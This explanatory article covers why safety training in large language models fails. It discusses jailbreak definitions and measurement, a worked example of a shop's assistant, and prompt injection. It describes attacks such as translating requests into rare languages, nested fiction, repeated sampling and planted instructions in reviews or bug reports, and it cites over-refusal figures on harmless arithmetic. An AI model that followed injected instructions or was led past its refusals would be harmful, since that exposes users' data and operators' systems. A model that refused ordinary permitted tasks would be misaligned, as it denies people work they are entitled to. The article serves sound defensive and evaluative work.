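# Failures of safety training in large language models, and why they recur across providers

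## How safety training fits into a deployed AI system

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, calculating at each step what is likely to come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do many customer-service assistants, coding tools and search engines. The companies that train the models and offer them to others, known as providers, also train them to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon or breaking into a stranger's computer. This safety training usually works, but people keep finding inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to do what its provider meant it to refuse. A jailbreak that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's.

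A chat product combines a trained model, filters that the provider runs around it, and usually software that a different business has built on top. Safety training changes only the model. Who can repair such a failure depends on which of these parts the refusal comes from.

### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) defines a language model as a function from a sequence of input tokens to a probability distribution over sequences of output tokens. In practice, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. Training means adjusting the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine these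 probabilities. A large model has billions of weights.

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text. At each position, a training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole training process for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the larger model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and that everything after pretraining took about nine days.

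A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as in an exam paper. It also has no general tendency to refuse requests, and may produce harmful instructions if they are a plausible continuation. Developers can remove some dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did with texts on hazardous biology for the models described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But a model that has learned a good deal of chemistry or computing will still be able to explain things that its provider does not want it to explain to everyone.

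Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to predict good answers to example requests. The same calculation trains the model to provide a soup recipe when asked for one and to refuse a request for help with poisoning a neighbour.

Preference optimisation follows. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. In the older method, which *Large Language Models* (2026) explains for engineers, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then practises producing answers that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the second model and trains on the pairs themselves. For each pair, it adjusts the weights so as to increase the quantity

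log [P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)] − log [P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)]

where P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and P₀ the probability that the same model gave to it before this stage began. The chosen answer gains ground on the rejected one. Nothing in the expression concerns safety, and a pair can just as well teach brevity or a friendly tone. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) accordingly lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style as things that developers instil by this one procedure.

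The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that was taught writing, instruction following and refusal in a single stage, using over 100,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The developers first considered using refusals written by people as the chosen answers. But the model assigned these low probability, and training it towards them made it refuse too much and lose other skills, so the developers had it generate its own refusals instead. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled three answers to each harmful prompt. When the model refused in one answer and complied in another, the refusal was used as the chosen answer and the unsafe answer as the rejected one. This method depends on the same model sometimes refusing and sometimes complying when given the same prompt.

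Refusals can be a small part of the training data. *Olmo 3*'s post-training mix, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has about 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, while one collection of ordinary chats supplies 302,406 examples. Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trains its models to apply the company's policies in that reasoning, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). This adds a step in which the model can work out that it should refuse, though the model has to learn that step too.

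### The weights, the provider's safeguards and the application

A model's weights hold everything it learns in training, including refusals. The provider controls the weights, and a business that rents access to a closed model normally cannot inspect them. The provider also decides what the model should refuse. OpenAI's public Model Spec separates hard rules from defaults that developers and users may change. Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise describes the values the model should apply. Both companies concede that their models do not always follow these documents.

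The provider runs external safeguards around the model's weights. The best known are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes about sensitive subjects, and searches across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. The provider can change these safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic, for example, sells one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards in fields such as biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safeguards are the only difference.

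The application consists of the instructions, documents, tools, permissions and ordinary code that a developer builds around the model. The developer controls it, and providers say explicitly that they cannot train it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model but not the rest of the product, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk.

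The system prompt, a standing instruction that developers write to precede each conversation, is easily mistaken for a control. The application may also add documents it has looked up. The model receives all of this as text, and how it responds depends on its training. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank conflicting instructions by source, with system messages first, then developer messages, user messages, and tool outputs. That ranking is also stored in the model's weights. When it fails and a model obeys an instruction planted in, say, a web page, engineers call this prompt injection.

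OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced hacking requests in an internal test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time with external safeguards in place. The rate rose only to 2.0% with those safeguards switched off, as they are for approved security professionals. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version retrained to refuse less, it was 95.0%. On these requests, then, nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals came from the model itself. The test doesn't show how much the external safeguards would have blocked if the model had complied more often, since they had almost nothing left to block.

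### Two requests to a shop's assistant

Suppose an online shop builds a customer-service assistant on a provider's model. The shop's developers write a system prompt that confines the assistant to orders, deliveries and products. They give it access to the returns policy and product pages, along with tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. Their code limits order lookups to the logged-in customer's own orders and holds any refund above £50 until an employee approves it.

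A customer writes that a £30 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's code checks the login and would stop the request if the login had expired. It then adds the system prompt and the relevant part of the returns policy, and sends all the text to the provider. A classifier checks the text and lets it through unless it raises a false alarm. The model might refuse without good reason, which is called over-refusal. More probably, it generates a call to the lookup tool, which the shop's code runs, and then a call to the refund tool. The code pays the refund because £30 is under the limit. If the kettle had cost £80, the code would have held the request for an employee, regardless of the model's reply.

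Another customer asks the same assistant how to turn cleaning products from the shop's catalogue into a poisonous gas. This customer also has a valid login, so the message goes on to the provider unless the shop has installed its own filter. The provider's classifier may block it there. What happens after a block varies. When Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it arranged for the user to get a notice and for a less capable model to take over the blocked request, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If the message does reach the model, the safety training favours a refusal because the request is dangerous, and the system prompt favours one because the request has nothing to do with shopping. If the model answers anyway, a check on the output can still cut the answer off. A later review of the traffic might also find the answer, but by then the customer has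 the text.

The refund limit and the restriction on lookups don't help against the second customer, because they limit what the assistant can do and the harm here is in what it writes. The shop also can't count on a classifier for every dangerous subject. OpenAI aims the activation classifiers of GPT-5.6 at sensitive domains and runs them on two of the three models in the family. If a harmful request falls outside the subjects that a provider's classifiers cover, the trained refusal may be most of the protection against it.

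### Learned tendencies and enforced rules

The £50 refund limit and the refusal to discuss poisonous gas look similar to the customer, who is denied a request in both cases, but the shop's code enforces the limit by comparing two numbers. Unless the code has a bug, the customer can plead, lie or write in verse without changing the result. If the developers had instead put the limit in the system prompt, as an instruction never to refund more than £50, the model would usually follow it, but not always.

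Safety training can make an answer less likely, but in a standard model it cannot reduce the answer's probability to zero. The last step of the model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero, based on the text that precedes it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero, though often vanishingly small. The software that picks the tokens can discard the least likely ones, but which tokens those are depends on the preceding text, part of which the user writes.

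*OLMo* (2024), which describes an early open model from the Allen Institute, reports toxicity scores at each stage of training. The pretrained model scored 81.4, with higher scores meaning more toxic output. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 14.4, and preference optimisation then lowered it to 1.7.

Current models are far more capable, but their safety training still fails on some harmful requests. In September 2026 Anthropic reported tests of its newest model on single harmful requests in seven languages, with the production safeguards off. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, 99.53% were. The grading was strict, and many of the responses that failed had discouraged the user while giving too much detail. The weights were the same in both runs, so the drop in failures from 5.33% to 0.47% came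 from the added text. Unlike an access rule, then, a trained refusal depends on the surrounding text, and if some text can strengthen it, other text can presumably weaken it.

OpenAI has estimated how often failures remain in everyday use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and graded the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its policy on harassment. This rate is low, but it describes ordinary traffic, in which few people try to get around the safety training. Someone who does try can look for the inputs on which that training is weakest.

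OpenAI says training leaves such gaps because no training process can cover every situation that real users will create, and because a model may give the right answers in training for reasons its developers did not intend, then behave differently when the situation changes. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. External safeguards only partly avoid the problem. When a classifier flags something, ordinary code blocks it regardless of what the user argues, but the classifier also learned what to flag from examples, and it misses some harmful content and flags some harmless content.

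### One model under many applications

Like nearly all shops, the one in the example did not train its own model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for their 32-billion-weight model cost $2.75 million, and leading providers' models are typically much larger. Renting a model is much cheaper. A large model trained on broad data and used as the basis for many different applications is called a foundation model. The shop's assistant, a bank's help desk and a school's homework tutor may all send their text to the same weights. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it listed four of its own products and platforms on which the model would run, as well as the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which other businesses reach it.

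Each of these applications inherits what the model has learned, including any weaknesses in its refusals. The same holds when one model hands work to another. OpenAI noted in July 2026 that its voice model GPT-Live-1 can pass complex tasks to other models, and that the results then reflect the safety training of whichever model did the work. The shop can add a filter or limit its assistant's tools, but this doesn't help the bank or the school, because the shop can't change the model's weights. The provider can retrain the model or put a new safeguard in front of it, which benefits every application that uses the provider's service.

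Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its provider can't control how it is used after release. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it warned that determined attackers could retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests, and that it would be unable to add protections afterwards or revoke access. Developers who want the safeguards around OpenAI's hosted models have to build them themselves. A later version may refuse more reliably, but releasing it doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

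## What counts as bypassing a model's safety training

A bypass of a model's safety training, in the full sense, meets three conditions: the provider meant the model to refuse the request, the model does refuse it when someone asks plainly, and a changed version of the input gets an answer that is really useful for the forbidden purpose. An alarming answer from a chatbot does not prove a bypass, because the provider may never have objected to the request, the model may have answered without any trickery, or the answer may be nonsense.

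Most of this definition comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023). They used the term "restricted behaviour" for anything that safety training teaches a model to avoid, and described a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt P that asks for such behaviour by submitting a modified prompt P′. To make sure their requests were forbidden, they adapted 32 from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run on their own models, and added another 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer. They then recorded whether the model refused, answered on topic or gave an unclear response, such as explaining how to make a bath bomb when asked about bombs. They didn't grade the answers for quality, because they were studying refusals.

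The requirement that the answer be useful comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which argued that an attacker gets the information they want only if the refusal fails and the model can still do the task well. Other definitions are looser. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), written for MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, defines a jailbreak as user input intended to get round safety constraints, which would include attempts that fail.

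### Hard cases

Researchers sometimes test models on requests that no provider has forbidden. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A model that answers a permitted question is working as intended, yet the earlier comparison had reported that jailbreaks were especially effective against OpenAI's ban on political uses. Often there was also no refusal to bypass, since the models in that comparison answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack.

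Policies also change, and they differ between companies. OpenAI once prohibited military uses of its models and later lifted the ban. The same exchange can therefore be a jailbreak of one company's model and ordinary use of another's, so a fair comparison of providers needs requests that all of them forbid. Souly and colleagues checked the usage policies of five companies and chose six categories that all five prohibited, such as violence and disinformation. People often mistake a leaked system prompt for a jailbreak. Anthropic says it does not try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, which the company publishes.

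Over-refusals on sensitive subjects are harder to classify. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite school arithmetic problems so that they involved topics such as bombs or drug trafficking, trying up to five themes for each problem until the model under test refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems. An attack that gets a correct answer to one of these problems bypasses a real refusal, but it also corrects an over-refusal, since no provider meant to forbid arithmetic.

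Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. If an input gets past the classifiers but unlocks only these probably harmless requests, Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak. It classified the technique that preceded the model's suspension in June 2026 as minor because weaker models could do the same work. In such cases the attacker has beaten a real safeguard, but for a purpose that the provider blocked only as a precaution.

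Confident but useless answers have caused more confusion. One published attack only translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and its inventors reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4. Their example seemed to show the beginning of bomb-making instructions, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full responses contained nothing anyone could act on. The translation still got the model to answer a forbidden request, which matters to developers because a more capable model might give a useful answer to the same input.

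When a product uses an external classifier, it matters whether the classifier or the model's safety training failed. Suppose a disguised request gets past the classifier, and the model answers because its training never taught it to refuse that request. The product as a whole meets all three conditions, since the classifier would have stopped the plain request, but nobody has bypassed the model's safety training, because the model had no refusal to get past. A prompt can also push a model past its own refusal and still run into a classifier that blocks the dangerous part, in which case the safety training has failed but the product as a whole has not. In June 2026, a user known as Pliny posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of anyone getting past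 its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

Removing a model's safety training is different from bypassing it. Anyone who has an open-weight model's files can retrain the model to remove its safety training, and then doesn't need to disguise a forbidden request. Dolphin, which Souly and colleagues used in their tests, is a version of the open-weight model Mixtral 8×7B that was retrained in this way. It often gives detailed answers to forbidden requests, even when they are stated plainly, and these answers can be useful to an attacker. Some researchers do count retraining as a jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues include it among their eight jailbreaks, and Goel and colleagues list it as a type of jailbreak attack. The distinction is still useful because a provider can teach its next model to recognise disguised requests, but not retraining.

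Finally, a model can misbehave when no one is attacking it. A user may ask a plain question and get an answer the provider meant to rule out, or have a harmless conversation that ends in an abusive reply from the model. The policy violations that OpenAI forecast for everyday ChatGPT traffic are largely of this sort. In these cases, the user encounters a gap in the safety training by accident, without getting around a refusal or altering the input.

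The boundary between a gap and a bypass is somewhat blurred because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. A model may refuse the same plain request 98 times and answer it twice, so someone who keeps repeating the request will eventually get an answer without changing anything. A changed input should therefore count as a bypass only if it gets an answer clearly more often than the plain request does over the same number of tries.

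### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

An input can meet all three conditions and still unlock very little. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it gets one harmful behaviour out of a system and universal if it unlocks a wide range of them. Breadth matters most when the harm takes several steps, as a cyberattack usually does, because an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may need another one at the next step. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones.

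A jailbreak is called "universal" if it unlocks a wide range of requests in one system, even if it doesn't work on another company's model. Jailbreaks that unlock only a narrow range may still work on several companies' models.

Success rates on single requests don't capture this breadth well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. This is closer to what a provider can hope to achieve with good safeguards, which is to make such jailbreaks expensive.

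### Strength and success

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model. Researchers usually calculate the rate over requests rather than individual tries. If an attack gets 50 tries at each of 100 requests and obtains at least one answer to 60 of them, they report 60%, even if nearly all of the 5,000 tries failed.

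Angell and colleagues use two measures that keep reliability apart from the best result. They had each model respond to every attack prompt ten times. A judge scored each response from 0, for something safe or irrelevant, to 1, for something fully helpful and harmful. With scores s₁ to s₁₀,

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Suppose nine of a prompt's ten responses score 0 and one scores 0.9. The prompt's strength (its mean score) is 0.09, and its success (its highest score) is 0.9. If all ten responses to a second prompt score 0.4, its strength and success are both 0.4. Angell and colleagues count an attack on a target model as successful if the highest score is at least 0.5, so only the first prompt counts, even though the second has more than four times its strength.

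Strength matters more to an attacker who can try only once, while success matters more to one who can try many times and recognise the one good answer among the bad ones. An attacker who lacks the expertise to recognise it gains less, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes this into account. Testers who sample only one response can't distinguish between the two measures. If they drew one of the erratic prompt's ten responses at random, they would have a nine in ten chance of recording a complete failure.

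### What repeated tries do to a success rate

If each try succeeds with the same probability p, and the tries are independent of each other, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If an attack succeeds on each try with probability p = 0.02, the probability that 100 tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The attacker therefore has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, even though the attack is no more likely to work on any single try.

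Published comparisons have ignored how many tries each method gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for another. The paper's own method had 392 tries at each request, and the other had one. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

Real tries may not be independent, though. If the software always picks the most probable token, a hundred tries may all produce the same refusal. An attacker who learns from each refusal can improve the odds, while a provider that notices the attempts may close the account. Some requests are also more likely to succeed than others. If a model always answers 2 of 100 forbidden requests and never answers the other 98, the average success rate per try is 2%. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker still has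 answers to only 2% of them, rather than the 87% expected if every try had an independent 2% chance of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of 49 settings for how the software picks tokens. The average chance of success on one try stayed near 20% under most settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once varied much more, because it depended on whether the successes were concentrated on a few requests or spread over many.

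Repeating a harmful request unchanged can work nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 160 prompts that included the dating-app question. They put each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times and got at least one successful response to 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, although the judges were not identical. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) with 50 requests that were more clearly harmful. When Llama 2 7B answered each request once, none of their three judges found a success. When it answered each 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, while one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. These results support the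 point that safety training makes harmful answers rare but does not eliminate them, although the percentages may not apply to current products because Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023.

### Weak judges and degraded answers

In 2024 Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ones. Five hired reviewers rated 1,361 responses to forbidden requests. A program that only looked for refusal phrases overrated the responses by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order from the reviewers, with a correlation of −0.39.

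Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether a response is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is. With "refused" equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, as does a reply that doesn't refuse but is as vague and unconvincing as possible. This judge overrated the responses by only 0.01 on average.

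Souly and colleagues then used it to score 37 attacks on three models of the time, including GPT-4o. Most attacks scored poorly, and usually much worse than their inventors had reported. But when the team counted only the best attack for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on every model, so an attacker with a large enough collection of attacks could still get nearly anything.

Many of the attacks also made the models worse at their tasks. To separate this effect from refusals, Souly and colleagues tried the attacks on Dolphin, which had no refusals to overcome. The attacks that were best at getting past refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

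A convincing answer can still be wrong, however, and checking a recipe for a weapon takes an expert. Nikolić and colleagues avoided the problem in early 2025 by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, attacked them, and marked the answers they got. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys, counting only the cases in which it got past the refusal:

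tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The 70-billion-weight version originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. An attack in which a second model keeps rephrasing the context of the request cut that accuracy by 91%, to roughly 8%. The largest loss in any experiment was 92%. Retraining the model to undo the refusal reduced its accuracy only slightly, so the damage came from the attacks rather than the refusal training. Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested on the bomb-themed maths problems, lost up to 26% of its accuracy, even though some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time.

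An attack's success rate did not clearly indicate how much ability the model lost under that attack, and larger models did not lose less. These results come from models released in 2024, and a refusal to do arithmetic is an artificial stand-in for a refusal to help with weapons. Still, the results show that some attacks preserve nearly all of a model's ability, so nobody can rely on the loss of ability as a protection.

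Weak judges remain a problem in 2026. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked three small open-weight models by translating requests into less common languages, a judge that searched for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%. Of 50 responses from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest. An attack that uses nested fictional scenes scored 37.3% with the language-model judge and zero with a specially trained classifier, and there is no way to know which was more accurate without human labels.

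Errors of this kind can make two equally safe models look different. Let a be the true share of harmful responses, h the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

h × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's responses are harmful and the judge classifies 80% of responses correctly for both models. For one model, the judge flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful responses is 46%. For the other, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. In practice, two judges frequently misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. A ranking of providers may therefore partly reflect how accurately the judge classifies each company's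 style of response.

### Comparing a model with itself

MLCommons measures how much worse a model does under attack than without one. Goel and colleagues sent 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of hazard to 39 open-weight systems, first as written and then in versions altered by known attacks. The same judge labelled all the responses. The result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = acceptable share without attack − acceptable share under attack

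The average share of acceptable responses fell by about 20 percentage points, from 79.89% without an attack to 60.07% under attack, and every system did worse under attack. About 20% of responses were unacceptable even without an attack, so the attacks don't explain all of the roughly 40% that were unacceptable under attack.

The judge's errors complicate even this comparison. On a test set built from attacked prompts, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable responses and missed 17.1% of the violations. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the plain prompts, because it flagged only about 20% of all the responses to them. If the judge does raise more false alarms on attacked prompts, part of the gap comes from the judge rather than the models.

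Goel and colleagues describe the benchmark as a draft and say that it does not measure risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. The benchmark gives every attack equal weight, including one that had almost no effect, whereas a real attacker would choose the most effective one. They planned a full version for early 2026, but MLCommons still presents the draft on its website.

The benchmark's text attacks also consist of a single message, and a model that resists those may fail over a longer conversation. In tests by Cisco, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one message and 24.68% with several.

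## How failures of the model differ from failures of the application

When the online shop's assistant does something wrong, the shop needs to know whether to change its own software or ask the provider to change the model. In a model-level failure, behaviour that the provider trained into the model fails, so the failure carries over to every application that uses the model. An application-level failure comes from how the application handles inputs, outputs, data or permissions. Four questions help to distinguish them. Whose rule did the assistant break? Who was the attacker? Does the failure persist when the same model runs in a different application? Does it persist when a different model runs in the same application?

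### What each answer shows

If a shop's assistant breaks a rule that the provider sets for everyone, such as a ban on helping people make chemical weapons, the model's safety training has probably failed. If it breaks a rule that only the shop has, such as a limit on discounts, the application is the first place to look, because the provider doesn't know about the rule. But if the shop put that rule in the system prompt, the model has failed too, because providers train models to follow developers' instructions. The shop's mistake was to rely on that training for a rule that ordinary code could have enforced.

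The attacker's identity shows which text the application should have distrusted and who is likely to be harmed. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants a forbidden answer. Prompt injection is direct when the user supplies the text that the model wrongly obeys. It is indirect when that text comes from an outside source, such as a web page or an email, and the user is then often the victim. But identifying the attacker doesn't establish whether the model or the application failed. A customer can unknowingly supply an injection by pasting in a document they haven't read. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also points out that an injection can deliver a jailbreak, and jailbreaking tactics can help an injection succeed. Sometimes there is no attacker, and the model has misread a request.

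If a shop's assistant gives a recipe for poison gas, and a bank's assistant running the same model gives the same recipe in reply to the same input, the shop's software did not cause the failure. A different result is less conclusive, because the bank may have a better system prompt, which can strengthen refusals without any change to the model, or its assistant may lack the tool that the attack needs. For example, a model may obey an attacker's instruction to issue a refund but do no harm because the assistant can't issue refunds. Testers should therefore record what the model tries to do as well as what damage follows. If the shop and the bank both rent the model, the provider's classifiers come with it, so the test covers the model and the classifiers together.

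The shop can also replace the model while keeping everything else the same. If the failure stops, the old model contributed to it. The new model may still be vulnerable, though, because the attacker may have tailored the input to the old one and may need only a little more work to defeat its replacement. If the failure continues, either the application is at fault or the two models share a weakness. Imagining a careful employee in the model's place, with the same documents and tools, helps distinguish these cases. If the lookup tool returned other customers' orders along with the right one, the employee would see them too, so the fault is in the tool. If the employee would ignore a request that several models obey, the models share a weakness.

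### Six failures of one assistant

The table applies the four questions to six things that could go wrong with the shop's assistant.

| Failure | Whose rule it breaks | Who attacks | Does it follow the model to another application? | Does it survive a change of model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a poisonous gas | The provider's and the shop's | The customer | Usually | Only if the new model shares the weakness |
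| A discount that the shop doesn't offer | The shop's | The customer | The model may be as easy to persuade, but the discount stays behind | Often, if no code checks the price |
| A leaked system prompt | The shop's, if it has such a rule | The customer | Usually | Often |
| A hidden instruction in a retrieved document | The shop's, and against the customer's wishes | An outsider | Yes, wherever the model reads untrusted text | Often, but at very different rates |
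| Model output that the shop runs as code | The shop's | The customer or an outsider | Only if the other application also runs the output | Yes |
| An over-powerful tool | The shop's | Anyone, or nobody | No | Yes |

The gas instructions are the clearest model-level failure. They also break the shop's rule to discuss only orders and products, but a stricter topic rule would protect only the shop.

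A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to offer 50% off has used a direct prompt injection, because the customer's text overrides the shop's instructions. If the model only promises the discount in the chat, the shop has to deal with a disappointed customer. If the model can also enter the discount through a tool, and the code accepts any figure, the shop loses money. Another model might be less likely to grant the discount, but a check against the price list works with any model.

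When a system prompt leaks, much depends on what the shop wrote in it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, tells developers to assume that users can discover everything in the model's hidden context. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that this includes tool descriptions and retrieved policy text as well as the system prompt. Even a leaked list of tools can help someone plan a more precise attack. But if the shop had put a database password in the prompt, the serious mistake would be the shop's, and moving the password elsewhere would fix it whichever model the shop used.

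If the shop's assistant answers questions about stock by writing a database query, and the shop's code runs that query without checking it, an attacker who can influence the query can reach the database. Vanna.AI, a software library that turns questions in plain language into database queries, had a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to run their own code on the computer, according to the course notes *Ch 2 — Prompt Injection*, which credit the security company JFrog. OWASP calls this kind of mistake improper output handling. It resembles trusting whatever a stranger types into a web form, and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* notes that web developers already know how to fix it, by validating the output and encoding it for the place where it will appear.

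OWASP's term for an over-powerful tool is excessive agency, and HackerDNA's course notes summarise its three causes. A tool may have functions the job doesn't require, connect through an account with too many permissions, or take irreversible actions without a person's approval. If the shop's lookup tool can also delete orders, a model that misunderstands an honest customer might delete one. If an attacker is involved, the consequences can spread well beyond one customer. The notes also describe a February 2026 incident investigated by the security company Snyk. Someone planted an instruction in a public bug report, without needing to contact the bot that would read it. The bot then carried out unauthorised actions, which led to a malicious release of Cline, a coding tool.

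### The dispute over indirect prompt injection

Suppose the shop's assistant reads product reviews to answer questions about kettles, and someone posts a review telling the assistant to send the customer's address to an outsider. A customer asks whether the kettle is noisy, the shop's code adds the reviews to the model's input, and the model follows the instruction. The customer did nothing wrong, and the shop's code ran as written. The provider can't forbid the model from sending addresses altogether, because the shop may sometimes want the assistant to send one to a courier.

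Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, considers it an attack on applications. His definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and part of that text runs as a command. Engineers blame the website for this, not the database. By the same reasoning, the shop is at fault, because it put a stranger's review into the same input as its own instructions and connected the model to a tool that can send addresses.

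Indirect prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. A website's developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. According to the software company Respan's (2026) guide to OWASP's list, the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents all reach the model as one stream of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. The shop can label the reviews as untrusted, but the label is just more text. Unlike a person reading a review, a model doesn't reliably distinguish the reviewer's text from instructions it should follow, and this is the main reason for calling indirect prompt injection a model fault.

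Experiments that Willison describes on his website support this view. Researchers rewrote injected text to keep its meaning but look less like the format that marks a particular speaker in the model's input. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%. The models' responses evidently depended on how the text looked, when they should have depended on where it came from. The researchers call this role confusion. One of their examples was a user's request for help making a drug, so the same weakness can also lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

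Providers try to teach models the distinction through instruction-hierarchy training. Developers create examples in which a low-ranking source, such as a web page, contradicts a high-ranking source, such as the system prompt. They train the model to follow the high-ranking source and treat the low-ranking one as information. They can use preference pairs for this, as they do for refusals. If a kettle review contains a planted instruction, the chosen answer tells the customer about the kettle and the rejected answer obeys the instruction. Like refusing, however, following the ranking is only a learned tendency, and some text can override it.

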